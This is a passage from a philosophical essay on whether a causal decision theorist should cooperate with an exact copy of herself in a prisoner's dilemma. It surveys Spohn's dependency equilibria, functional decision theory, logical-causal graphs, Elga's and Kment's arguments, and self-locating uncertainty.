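This is Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's decision and act in place of the prediction. D₁ causes A₁ but has no effect on D₂ or A₂. If D₁ had been different and X the same, the copy would still have acted as she did, so defecting is better by 2. Spohn's procedure for deleting decision nodes gives the same answer, because neither decision has an effect that could leave an arrow between the two acts.

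The two people are still certain to match, because X fixes both decisions. But X was complete at noon, so neither person's choice now determines what kind of state it was. If one of them cooperates, she only learns that X was a state that leads to cooperation.

### Having been committed all along

Spohn's defence of one-boxing gives a way to treat people who first hear of the game at one o'clock as if they had decided in the morning. Perhaps the original was already committed to cooperating, although she had never thought about copies, and both people inherited that commitment. The graph would then be the same as for the morning decision, with the commitment replacing D.

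It is not enough that the original would have cooperated if she had faced the problem. That is true of any agent whose state leads to cooperation, and a defector would likewise have defected. X stands for exactly this kind of state in Eells's graph, where the answer is to defect.

A general policy is a better candidate. Someone might have resolved years ago to always act in the way she would have wanted to commit herself to. That resolution was a real decision, and it could cause both copies to cooperate even if she had never worked out what it implied for copies. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *can you control the past* similarly recommends setting aside time now to think through hypothetical cases and choose one's commitments. But few people have made such a resolution, and an agent who hasn't made one by noon can't cause both choices by making one at one o'clock.

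*Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) includes a dialogue between a proponent of Spohn's view and an opponent, whose doubts Spohn says he still feels strongly. The proponent holds that rationality itself, rather than a past resolution, commits the agent, as Spohn does about Newcomb's problem.

This claim is circular when applied to the copies. The original's rationality committed her to cooperating only if rationality requires cooperating, but the causalist argument for cooperating relied on her having already made a decision that causes both acts. If she accepted the standard causalist theory at noon, both people inherited the view that they should defect.

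Spohn also argues that an agent can place her decision as early as she likes, and that placing it early is rational because doing so has higher expected utility. This is good advice before noon. After noon, whether she decided in the morning is a fact about the past, and she cannot change it by modelling her situation differently.

Habits may be more plausible than tacit commitments as causes of both acts, because people form them without considering every case they will cover, and a copy would inherit them. *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear, 2026) discusses habits alongside the "tickle" defence, the usual name for Eells's appeal to what agents know of their own desires. Suppose the agent plays a stranger today, with the payoffs used above. She will be copied tomorrow, and she and her copy will then play each other n times without learning the results. Cooperating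 today lowers her payoff by 2, but suppose it also strengthens a habit that, in each later game, raises the probability that both cooperate by h and lowers the probability that both defect by h. Each of them then gains h per game on average, so a causalist would find cooperating today worthwhile if nh is above 2. If h is 0.05, that requires more than 40 later games.

This reasoning is entirely causal, but it applies only to what she does before the copying. Afterwards, each person's acts strengthen only her own habit. If the habit leaves her free to deliberate, she should still defect under CDT.

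### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's own extension of his argument to the prisoner's dilemma covers any two rational players, not only copies. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does best given what the other does and the two choose independently. Spohn drops the assumption of independence and defines a dependency equilibrium.

Let p be a probability distribution over pairs of acts, one for Ann and one for Bob. Roughly, p is a dependency equilibrium if every act that a player performs with positive probability has the highest expected utility for that player, conditional on performing it. This rough version breaks down when an act has probability zero, because probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. Spohn's official definition therefore approaches p through a sequence of distributions p¹, p², … that give every pair of acts a positive probability.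 The distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if some such sequence converges to p and satisfies the following condition for every act a that Ann performs with positive probability under p and every alternative a′:

lim Σ pʳ(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ lim Σ pʳ(b | a′) u(a′, b)

The sums are over Bob's acts b, u is Ann's utility, and the limits are taken as r grows. The same sequence must satisfy the corresponding condition for Bob.

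With the same payoffs as before, mutual cooperation meets the definition. Suppose that, for a small positive ε, the probability that both players defect is ε, the probability that only Ann defects is ε², the probability that only Bob defects is also ε², and both cooperate the rest of the time. If Ann defects, the probability that Bob defects too is ε/(ε + ε²), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks towards 0. The value of defecting therefore approaches 2, while the value of cooperating approaches 3.

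Mutual defection meets the definition too. Suppose each player cooperates with probability ε, independently of the other. Bob then almost certainly defects whatever Ann does, so as ε approaches 0, her expected payoff approaches 0 if she cooperates (3ε) and 2 if she defects (2 + 3ε). The definition requires only one suitable sequence, and the two equilibria use different ones. Under mutual cooperation, a player who unexpectedly defects should conclude that the other has defected as well, while under mutual defection, a player who unexpectedly cooperates should still expect the other to defect.

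In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) proves general results that cover both cases. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and so is any pair of acts at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium.

There are also infinitely many equilibria between these two. For any s between 0 and 1, suppose each player cooperates with probability s. Suppose also that Bob cooperates with probability (2 + s)/3 if Ann cooperates and s/3 if she defects, and likewise for Ann given Bob's act. By these conditional probabilities, cooperating and defecting both have an expected payoff of 2 + s, so neither player expects to do better with one than with the other.

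Spohn therefore needs a further principle to select among the equilibria, and he chooses the Pareto-optimal one: no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Here that is mutual cooperation, because no dependency equilibrium gives Ann more than 3. If she cooperates with positive probability, her expected payoff equals the value of cooperating, which is at most 3. If she never cooperates, Bob would get 0 by cooperating and at least 2 by defecting, so he always defects and she gets 2.

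Spohn defends this principle on the grounds that only the Pareto-optimal equilibrium allows the players to maximise conditional expected utility individually. But in the equilibrium of mutual defection, Ann already maximises her conditional expected utility relative to her own conditional probabilities. She would do better if different conditional probabilities were correct, but that gives her no reason to adopt them. The opponent in Spohn's dialogue complains that the players seem to choose their beliefs based on the expected utility those beliefs give them. The proponent denies this, saying that the players believe in each other's rationality and that this belief has consequences. This reply answers the complaint only if their shared rationality already favours cooperation, which is the point at issue.

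Spohn agrees that both players should cooperate, but he thinks the simpler argument, that they should do so because their acts are bound to match, is too quick. One reason is that mutual defection also satisfies its premise, which he calls the mirror principle. His own definition also permits mutual defection until he adds Pareto-optimality.

The selection principle is not needed to exclude mutual defection between exact copies if their choices match even for very improbable acts. Cooperating then always yields 3 and defecting 2, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium left. But this argument is the same as the evidentialist calculation.

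### Whether a dependency equilibrium has a cause

Spohn wants the argument to rest on more than a correlation. He compares his dependency equilibria with the correlated equilibria that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In Aumann's version, a chance device selects a pair of acts and tells each player only her own part. Each player then asks whether she would gain by departing from it while the probabilities of the other player's acts stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma she always gains by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In a dependency equilibrium, those probabilities change when she considers a different act. A causalist can accept this only if something the player controls influences what the other player does.

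Spohn draws a double arrow, representing mutual influence, between the players' decision situations, the states of belief and desire that lead to their acts. He takes these states to extend over time, so they can influence each other without a causal loop. Neither act influences the other, and he argues that this preserves the independence that the prisoner's dilemma requires.

He anticipates the objection that the prisoners sit in separate cells and cannot influence each other's deliberation either. He accepts that one may describe the case this way and that both players should then defect, but he thinks they should see their decision situations as entangled even without communication. When the opponent asks how this could happen, the proponent replies that photons can be entangled and asks why people should not be. This comparison does not identify any process by which one person's deliberation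 could affect another's, and the case as described rules out such a process for copies who have been in separate rooms since noon.

Spohn later put more weight on a joint cause of the two decision situations. Exact copies have a joint cause, the original's state at noon. But unless that state included a decision to cooperate, the causal structure is the same as in Eells's graph, and both people should defect under CDT. Later mathematical work, including *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022), has studied the equations that define dependency equilibria, which Spohn found messy to solve. Solving them identifies which correlations are stable but cannot show whether a player's decision produces the correlation.

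### Why not reconsider?

The case for causalist cooperation is therefore strongest when the agent really did decide in the morning. Even then, at one o'clock each person remembers deciding to cooperate and sees that she could defect instead. If she applies CDT afresh, she should defect, because defecting still gets her 2 more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons in the same way, and both get 2.

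An agent who foresees this in the morning may still have reason to decide to cooperate. Suppose her decision has probability k of lasting until she acts, and that otherwise both people reconsider and defect. Deciding to cooperate then has an expected payoff of 3k + 2(1 − k), or 2 + k, compared with 2 for deciding to defect. So if making the decision has no downside of its own, she does better by deciding to cooperate whenever there is any chance that the decision will last. But this gives neither person a reason to keep to the decision at one o'clock.

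Spohn's reply rests on his strong sense of "decide", which rules out reconsidering. He draws on the philosopher Edward McClennen's distinction between sophisticated and resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and makes the best present choice given that prediction. A resolute chooser settles her present and future acts together and then carries them out. Spohn thinks both can follow the same decision rule and that they differ only in when they decide. He thinks a resolute agent may have to guard against weakness of will, but she needs no outside help to keep her resolution, because being rational won't lead her to break it.

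The opponent points out that either player would do better by breaking the entanglement. The proponent calls this the hardest question of all and admits that the dilemma differs from the toxin puzzle, where an agent who was not fully decided would lose her own reward. A player who breaks her commitment in the dilemma harms the other player but apparently not herself. The proponent asks why there could not be joint commitments that are irrational for an individual to violate, but he does not explain what would make violating them irrational.

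Spohn then settles for a weaker claim, that cooperation is one rational option among others. This suits his larger aim of defending cooperation when the same players meet a fixed number of times. The usual argument against it starts from the last round, where both must defect, and works backwards to the first. If rational players may cooperate in a single game, the first step of that argument fails. But the weaker claim does not answer a causalist who plays only once, because CDT ranks defecting above cooperating by 2 unless something in the situation has changed.

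If one person reconsiders, their exact copy will too, but neither causes the other to do so, so reconsidering isn't self-defeating under CDT. If sticking to the decision means cooperating and abandoning it means defecting, the two options have the same payoffs as before. The copies therefore face the original dilemma again, and CDT gives the same answer.

A commitment works for a causalist if it changes what she can do or what she gains by doing it. Suppose that in the morning the agent arranges for anyone who defects to pay a fine of f. Defecting then brings 5 − f if the other person cooperates and 2 − f if the other person defects, compared with 3 and 0 for cooperating. If f is greater than 2, cooperating is better whatever the other person does. The arrangement raises each person's payoff from 2 to 3, so it is worth up to 1 to each of them. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection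 in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a similar external mechanism, in which players make commitments before the game and lose enough by breaking them that they keep them. CDT endorses cooperating at one o'clock under such an arrangement, but only because the fine means the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Binding oneself and its limits

Some philosophers think an agent can have reason to keep to a plan even when there is no fine for breaking it. In *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor* (1989), David Gauthier assessed ways of deliberating partly by how well they serve the people who use them. If an agent benefits from being someone who carries out cooperative plans, an approach of this kind can count carrying them out as rational even when a different act would bring her more at the time. On this view, the agent who decided in the morning should keep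 to her decision. Causalists usually reply that a disposition worth having can still lead to an irrational act. Defecting at one o'clock would not undo any benefit she has already received from having been a cooperator.

Christopher Meacham examined a related defence of standard decision theory in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that it does not count against a decision rule that it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham pointed out that this would also protect CDT from the complaint that two-boxers end up poor, because a causalist who could bind herself before the prediction would bind herself to take one box and get the million. He suggested rejecting the defence.

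Meacham also developed an alternative called cohesive decision theory. Roughly, it tells an agent to do what she would initially have wanted to bind herself to do, whether or not she did. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, note that it agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem. Someone whom the machine copied at noon would have wanted, that morning, to bind both herself and her copy to cooperate, so both should cooperate even if they first hear of the game at one o'clock. The theory doesn't require an actual earlier decision, so it avoids Spohn's difficulty about whether an unreflective agent had already decided. But it replaces CDT's rule, because it recommends an act whose causal consequences, at the time of choice, are worse by 2.

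An agent who follows CDT's rule can still revise herself to follow a different rule later, but the timing limits what she can gain. Suppose she considers this only at half past twelve, after the copying. If she makes herself cooperate with the existing copy, she loses 2 without changing what the copy does. She therefore rejects the revision, and the copy rejects it for the same reason. Both would have gained if both had revised themselves, but neither revision would have caused the other.

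Each of them does have reason to become someone who will cooperate with copies made from her later. If a second machine copies one of them at two o'clock, her revised state will cause both resulting people to cooperate, and each will get 3 instead of 2. A causalist who revises herself will therefore cooperate with a copy made after the revision, because the revision helped to cause its choice, but defect against an equally exact copy made before it. She would also defect against a double who had always existed elsewhere and shared no past with her, such as Leslie's stone-thrower in the other half of the universe, because no decision she made at any time could have caused the double's choice.

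## Changing what counts as causal influence between copies

An agent who learns of the game only after the copying cannot influence the copy's choice through ordinary causation. Some theorists agree that agents should choose whatever has the best effects, but argue that causal decision theorists define "effect" too narrowly.

### One function, two computations

Two calculators on different continents both show 56 when someone enters 7 × 8 on each. The displays agree because both devices compute the same function and 7 × 8 is 56, not because one display causes the other.

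The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built his timeless decision theory (2010) around this kind of explanation. In this theory, an agent thinks of her choice as the output of an abstract computation, and chooses as if she were determining that output everywhere the computation runs. He and Nate Soares later developed the theory into functional decision theory (FDT), which Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended in a philosophy journal in 2020.

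Let F be the output of the function that both people compute, and let A₁ and A₂ be the agent's act and the copy's:

A₁ ← F → A₂

Both acts also have arrows to the agent's payoff. If she sets F to "cooperate", both people cooperate and she gets 3. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets 2, so she should cooperate.

The graph has the same shape as the one for a decision made before the copying. But Spohn's decision node is an ordinary event in time, so it must come before the copying to cause both acts. Because F has no date or location, the argument also applies when the two people first hear of the game in their separate rooms, and when the double shares no past with the agent.

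A causalist will doubt that a mathematical function can cause anything. We can usually say what would have happened if a cause had been different, but a function's output for a given input could not have been different, any more than 7 × 8 could have been 57. To evaluate the option she rejects, an agent who follows FDT has to suppose something mathematically false and work out what else would change. If 7 × 8 were 57, both calculators would presumably show 57, but it is unclear whether seven rows of eight eggs would include an extra egg. It seems clear enough what should change when the other agent is an exact copy. If the other agent only reasons similarly, FDT needs a rule for how far the change spreads.

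MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this an epistemic problem. A causalist could in principle learn the effects of her options by experiment, assigning acts at random to agents like herself in the same situation and recording their payoffs. An evidentialist only has to watch such agents choose. MacDermott and colleagues know of no procedure, even in principle, for learning what depends on the output of a function, and think one would require a formal theory of logical causality.

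Defenders of FDT could give up the word "cause". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe arguments of this type as causalist "or perhaps pseudo-causalist", because the agent chooses the logical fact of what she chooses. The best defence is that her deliberation settles F in the same sense that it settles her own act. The function has only one output for this input, so she can't consistently treat the copy's act as already fixed while her own is undecided.

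The causalist can reply that her deliberation is a physical process in one room, and that if someone interrupted it, the copy would still choose as before. A defender of functional decision theory will say that an interruption stops one computation without changing what the function F returns. That is true, and it shows that F helps explain why the copies match. But the causalist wanted to know whether either person controls F, and it doesn't show that either does.

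### Intervening on the act or on the rule

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to state the disagreement more precisely. These graphs add a node for each ordinary variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code, which compiles into the same rule for both. If S is the code and R₁ and R₂ are the two rules, the graph is:

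A₁ ← R₁ ← S → R₂ → A₂

If the agent evaluates her options by intervening on A₁, she cuts the arrow from R₁, as in Pearl's method. Her credence q that the copy cooperates does not change, so defecting is better by 2.

She might intervene on R₁ instead. This cuts the arrow from S, but R₁ still does not influence anything on the copy's side, so the rule "defect" is also better by 2. Choosing a rule instead of an act is therefore not enough to make a causalist cooperate.

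It becomes enough under a different idea of what changing R₁ involves. Changing the result of compiling the code on one machine affects one agent, but changing how the code compiles everywhere affects both. On the second interpretation, the agent's rule has an arrow to the copy's:

A₁ ← R₁ → R₂ → A₂

Setting R₁ to "cooperate" now gives 3 and setting it to "defect" gives 2. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal graph and define FDT as choosing the best rule in one.

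They classify decision theories along two dimensions. The first is whether the agent conditions on her choice, intervenes in a physical causal graph, or intervenes in a logical-causal one. The second is whether she chooses an act based on her observations ("updateful") or a rule without regard to them ("updateless"). To separate the theories, they add a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

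| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT (updateless) | one box | one box | cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT matters most. An agent who follows this theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction physically depends on her rule. But she defects against her copy because its rule comes from the code they share, not from her rule. So even if Newcomb's problem persuades a causalist to choose rules instead of acts, she would still have no reason to cooperate with a copy.

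Updateful FDT leads to cooperation even though the agent chooses an act. To get this result, MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between the agent's rule and her act, so that her choice of act determines the rule, which in turn determines what the copy does.

They agree that the logical-causal graph uses a different notion of causality from the physical graph, but point out that a causal model only needs to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. A defender of the logical-causal graph could add that the physical intervention changes only one agent's rule, so the two agents are no longer exact copies. However, causalists already accept that their calculation involves imagining that the copies differ.

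So both graphs are legitimate models, but this doesn't tell the agent which to use. MacDermott and colleagues also think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about questionable cases such as the smoking gene. EDT already recommends cooperating with an exact copy, and logical causation adds nothing to its calculation.

### Causation from the agent's point of view

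Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, starts instead from what people use causal beliefs for. Lewis would not call anything "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain a rational person's credences, and Price wants a similar standard for causation. He holds that causal beliefs serve to supply the probabilities of outcomes given acts, as judged by the person deliberating. An outcome depends causally on her act if, judged from her position as deliberator, it is still more probable given the act.

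He argues for this with a bet on a fair coin. God offers an agent $100 if she bets on heads and wins, or $50 if she bets on tails and wins, and a losing bet costs nothing. Going by the coin's chances, betting on heads has an expected value of $50 and betting on tails $25. Satan then truthfully tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time. Given this information, the expected values are $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails.

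Lewis held that someone with foreknowledge of a chance event should rely on it and ignore the chances, so here the agent should bet on tails. But suppose she may also decline to bet. From Satan she then knows only how the coin will land if she bets, and in Lewis's version of CDT she may not use probabilities conditional on her acts, so she goes back to the chances and picks heads. It would be strange if the option of refusing free money changed which bet was better. Lewis excluded cases of foreknowledge from his theory, but Price finds this unsatisfactory because some of them are Newcomb problems.

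Price proposes treating such cases as ones where causation is strange, so that causal dependence still matches evidential dependence. Applied to an exact copy, this seems to favour cooperating. The copy reasons exactly as the agent does, so deliberating doesn't weaken the correlation between their choices. From her point of view, the copy will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, so her act counts as a cause of the copy's. The same is true from the copy's point of view. Each act would then be a cause of the other, but only from the point of view of the agent performing it.

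Price sides with evidentialists about the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and with causalists about more realistic ones. It is less clear where copies fit. Two identical machines with identical inputs are not supernatural, but their choices are as tightly correlated with each other as any oracle's forecast is with the event it predicts.

Price expects experts to regard his proposal as "little more than a verbal trick", on the grounds that calling a correlation "causal" doesn't make it rational to act on it. He thinks one-boxing is rational whichever way we use the word "cause". We can let the word follow the evidence, in which case CDT recommends one-boxing, or we can keep a more conventional notion of causation and accept that causal beliefs are a bad guide in a few odd cases.

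This answers the complaint about words, but it won't persuade a causalist who wants to keep her theory. If she keeps the conventional notion of causation, Price is asking her to act against CDT. His reason for cooperating is then the evidential one, which he has to defend as such.

### If she had cooperated

Stalnaker's formula does not specify how to evaluate the conditional "if I did A, S would come about", and some philosophers have tried to change how causal decision theorists evaluate it.

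Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so the original's state at noon and the inputs since then fix what both people do. Suppose also that both are going to defect. If the agent had cooperated, either the past or the laws would have been different. On Lewis's account of such conditionals, the past would have been the same until about the time of her choice, when a small violation of the laws (a "miracle") would have made her cooperate. Nothing would have changed in the other room, so the copy would still have defected and she would have got 0. On a "backtracking" reading, the original's state at noon would have been different. The copy would have inherited the difference and cooperated, and the agent would have got 3.

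In 1981, Terence Horgan defended a backtracking reading of the conditionals in Newcomb's problem. He argued that these conditionals are vague, and that context determines which similarities to the actual world matter. One can hold fixed either what the boxes contain or that the predictor is right. Horgan preferred the second for this decision because the agent is almost certain that the predictor is right. If she holds the contents fixed, she has to give weight to situations in which the predictor is wrong.

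With an exact copy, the corresponding choice is to hold fixed that the two acts match. Then "if I cooperated, the copy would cooperate" is true, and "if I defected, the copy would cooperate" is false. Without modification, Stalnaker's formula gives 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

Causalists say that these conditionals describe what an act indicates, not what it causes. Cooper and colleagues list Horgan among the defenders of EDT. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, a post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, explains how Jordan Howard Sobel built the causalist's requirement into the conditional itself. Sobel's conditional is true only if the outcome is going to happen and would still happen if the agent did the act, or if it is not going to happen but would happen as a causal consequence of the act. If the copy is going to defect, its cooperation meets neither condition.

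Horgan's best reply is that the causalist also has to choose what to hold fixed. She can't justify her choice by appealing to dominance, since the dominance argument already assumes that the copy's act stays the same when hers varies. She can answer that her choice follows from caring about effects, and for a long time this answer seemed complete.

### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

Elga (2021), himself a causalist, shows in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that holding fixed everything one cannot influence is harder than it sounds. He describes two decisions about whether to raise a hand, both involving a deterministic theory D that the agent thinks is probably true.

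- In the first, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about being right, so it seems obvious that she should raise it.
- In the second, H is the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gains M if H is true, and also gains T if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence H, so a causalist says that she should keep her hand down, however small T is compared with M.

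Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. Write P↑ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ for those on the supposition that she doesn't. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The answer to the first decision requires P↑(D) > P↓(not D).
2. The answer to the second, for all positive M and T, requires P↓(H) ≥ P↑(H).
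3. If her hand is up and D is true, H must be true, so P↑(H) ≥ P↑(D).
4. If her hand is down and H is true, D must be false, so P↓(not D) ≥ P↓(H).

Steps 2 to 4 together imply that P↓(not D) ≥ P↑(D), which contradicts step 1.

Elga describes several ways to avoid the problem but does not choose one. A causalist could follow Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer in holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary, but she would then give up the causalist answer to the second decision.

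This is not enough by itself to give a causalist reason to cooperate with a copy, though it seems to help the case. If the agent had cooperated under the same laws, something earlier would have been different, but not necessarily the original's state at noon. The copying might have been slightly inaccurate, or a noise might have reached only one of the rooms. In either case the copy could still have defected. With the usual payoffs, the agent has reason to cooperate only if her credence that the difference would have affected both people is above 2/3. To be certain that it would have affected both, she must also hold fixed that the copies match, as Horgan would, and holding the laws fixed does not require that.

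Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) defends the causalist answers to both of Elga's problems. Elga assumes that the agent has the same probabilities in both decisions. Fusco points out that learning what the prizes are may make the agent more confident that she will choose one act, which changes her beliefs about anything correlated with that act.

In one of Fusco's examples, an agent can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. She starts out 75 per cent confident that it forecast she would stay. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so she becomes more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look even better. In another problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she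 would stay, and she can collect a further $5 in Secaucus whatever it forecast. Going is now better by $5 throughout her deliberation. She starts with the same beliefs in both problems, but stays in the first and goes in the second. Elga's proof concerns a single set of probabilities, but the agent's probabilities differ between the two problems by the time she acts.

With an exact copy, this kind of deliberation still ends in defection. Suppose the agent is at first 90 per cent confident that both will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 4.7. As she becomes inclined to defect, she also comes to expect the copy to defect, and the two values fall towards 0 and 2, but defecting is always worth 2 more. Fusco's answer therefore protects the standard causalist position and does not help a causalist justify cooperating. It also does not change the meaning of "cause".

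### Keeping the match fixed

The strongest case for cooperating under determinism comes from a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. An agent is certain of determinism. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together necessitate that she keeps her arm down. Her payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

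Raising her arm leaves her $9 better off than keeping it down, whether or not P is true, and she cannot influence P. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Most people would keep it down.

The payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, where raising the arm corresponds to defecting and P being true corresponds to the copy cooperating. The bet therefore has the same structure as a dilemma with an exact copy, except that the state of the universe yesterday takes the copy's place. A causalist who would keep her arm down has to explain why she would defect against the copy.

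Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks the bet shows that standard CDT misuses causal beliefs. He proposes that an agent who is certain of a fact, and certain that her decision does not affect it, should remain certain of it when she considers each option. He regards doing otherwise as a form of wishful thinking. The facts she doesn't affect include the past and the laws of nature.

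For two exact copies, the laws and the facts about the copying guarantee that their acts match. Neither copy affects that guarantee, so on Kment's principle each must hold it fixed when considering either cooperating or defecting. Cooperating then yields 3 and defecting 2. Kment does not discuss copies, but he reaches a parallel result for a version of Newcomb's problem in which such facts guarantee that the prediction is correct. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

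Kment keeps the ordinary meaning of "cause" and agrees that one-boxing does not cause the million to be in the box. A causalist can still object that he has changed the theory, since she was supposed to hold fixed whatever her act does not influence, but he lets the copy's act vary. His best reply is that she can't hold all of it fixed either. The copy's act and the guaranteed match are both beyond her influence, and together they settle what she does, so she has to give up one of them to consider doing anything else. Under standard CDT, she gives up the match, but the rule of holding fixed what she doesn't influence does not justify giving up the match rather than the copy's act.

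Cooperators can use the same point to answer the argument that a friend who could see what the copy does would always advise defecting. Kment agrees that an agent should defer to a better-informed version of herself, but he thinks this adviser should know all the facts the agent doesn't affect. Such an adviser would know both what the copy does and that the copies match, and so would know what the agent will do. The adviser could not compare that act with the alternative, which contradicts what she knows, so the friend can recommend defecting only by ignoring the fact that the copies match.

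Some causalists, including James Joyce, reply that an agent whose act is already determined has no real choice, so she should compare her options on the assumption that her act is not determined. For copies, this would mean assuming that the two might choose differently, and she would defect. Kment tests this reply with a bet on determinism, offered to an agent who is almost certain that determinism is true. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. If she ignores the possibility that her act is determined, she should choose the second option, which seems absurd.

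When an agent is unsure whether facts beyond her influence settle her act, Kment's rule is to average the evidential and causal values. For an option A:

U(A) = k × (evidential value of A if they do) + (1 − k) × (causal value of A if they don't)

Here k is her credence that those facts settle whether she does A, assuming they leave A possible. Suppose the copies are certain to match if their acts are settled, and k is the same for both options. Then cooperating is worth 3k + 3q(1 − k) and defecting is worth 2k + (2 + 3q)(1 − k), so cooperating is better if k is above 2/3.

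The two-thirds threshold applies to k, her credence that her act is settled given that A is possible, rather than to d, her overall credence that her act is settled. Assuming that A is possible excludes the cases in which her act is settled the other way. If she thinks each act is equally likely when her act is settled, then k is d/(2 − d), which exceeds 2/3 only when d is above 4/5.

Kment's theory also treats exact copies very differently from nearly exact ones. Suppose the agent learns that tiny chance events could make her and her copy choose differently, although they still have a 99.99 per cent chance of matching. If nothing beyond her influence settles her act and q is 1/2, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.5. If she were certain that the match was guaranteed, cooperating would be worth 3 and defecting 2. Kment defends the same jump in Newcomb's problem. The values depend on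 what the agent believes on the assumption that each option is possible, and those beliefs change abruptly once she is certain that her act is settled. A causalist who adopts his theory should still defect against any copy that she knows could choose differently by chance, however unlikely that is.

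## Not knowing which copy one is

A causalist can revise her beliefs about herself while keeping the ordinary meaning of "cause" and holding the copy's act fixed. The two people in the separate rooms have the same memories and thoughts, and their rooms look the same. Each may therefore know exactly what the machine did at noon without knowing whether she is the original or the copy. Each player's choice affects both payoffs, so a player who doesn't know which one she is doesn't know whose payoff she is raising and whose she is lowering.

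### Beliefs about one's own position

A self-locating belief is a belief about which person or copy one is, or about what time it is. Someone can know everything else about the world and still not know this, just as a visitor with a perfect map of a building may not know which room she is in.

The usual rule in this literature is generalised thirding (GT), also called the self-indication assumption. It makes an agent's credence in being at a given position proportional to the expected number of times an agent like her is at that position. Cooper and colleagues write it as follows, with #(s) for the number of times position s occurs and the sum running over all positions:

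P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)]

If the machine always makes exactly one copy, each of the two positions occurs once, so each person has credence 1/2 in being the original. Other rules give the same answer here, but they disagree with GT when the number of copies is uncertain. Suppose the machine makes a copy only if a fair coin lands tails. The possible positions are then the original after heads, the original after tails, and the copy after tails. The expected number of occurrences of each is 1/2, so GT gives each a credence of 1/3, and the credence in tails is 2/3. The main alternative, halfing, keeps the credence in tails at 1/2 and divides it between the two people who exist after tails.

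### The calculation for copies A and B

Call the original A and the copy B. With the usual payoffs, an agent who cooperates instead of defecting changes the two payoffs by these amounts, whatever the other player does:

| | Change in A's payoff | Change in B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is A | −2 | +3 |
| The agent is B | +3 | −2 |

Suppose first that the agent cares only about A's payoff, whoever she herself turns out to be. With credence 1/2 in each position, cooperating has an expected advantage of

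½ × (−2) + ½ × 3 = ½

so she should cooperate. This calculation keeps to CDT, since she holds the other player's act fixed.

Now suppose that she cares about "my payoff". If she is A, that means A's payoff, and cooperating lowers it by 2. If she is B, it means B's payoff, and cooperating lowers that by 2 as well:

½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2) = −2

She should defect, by the same margin as an agent who knows who she is.

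More generally, let b be her credence that she is B. If she cares about A's payoff, the advantage of cooperating is 3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2, which is positive when b is above 2/5. If she cares about "my payoff", the advantage is −2 for every b. Uncertainty about which copy she is therefore gives her no reason to cooperate unless she also has a suitable preference, such as caring about A's payoff.

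### Whether both copies would care about one person

A preference about "me" is indexical, meaning that its object changes with the person who holds it. Self-interest is normally indexical. Before noon the original wants to do well. After the machine duplicates her state of mind, A in one room and B in the other both think "I want to do well", but A wants this for A and B wants it for B.

Both would care about A only if the original had a wish about one particular person, under a description that still referred to that person after the copying, such as "the one who existed before noon". Few self-interested people have such a wish. If a copy learned that she was the copy, she would presumably be sorry to hear that the original would get all the money.

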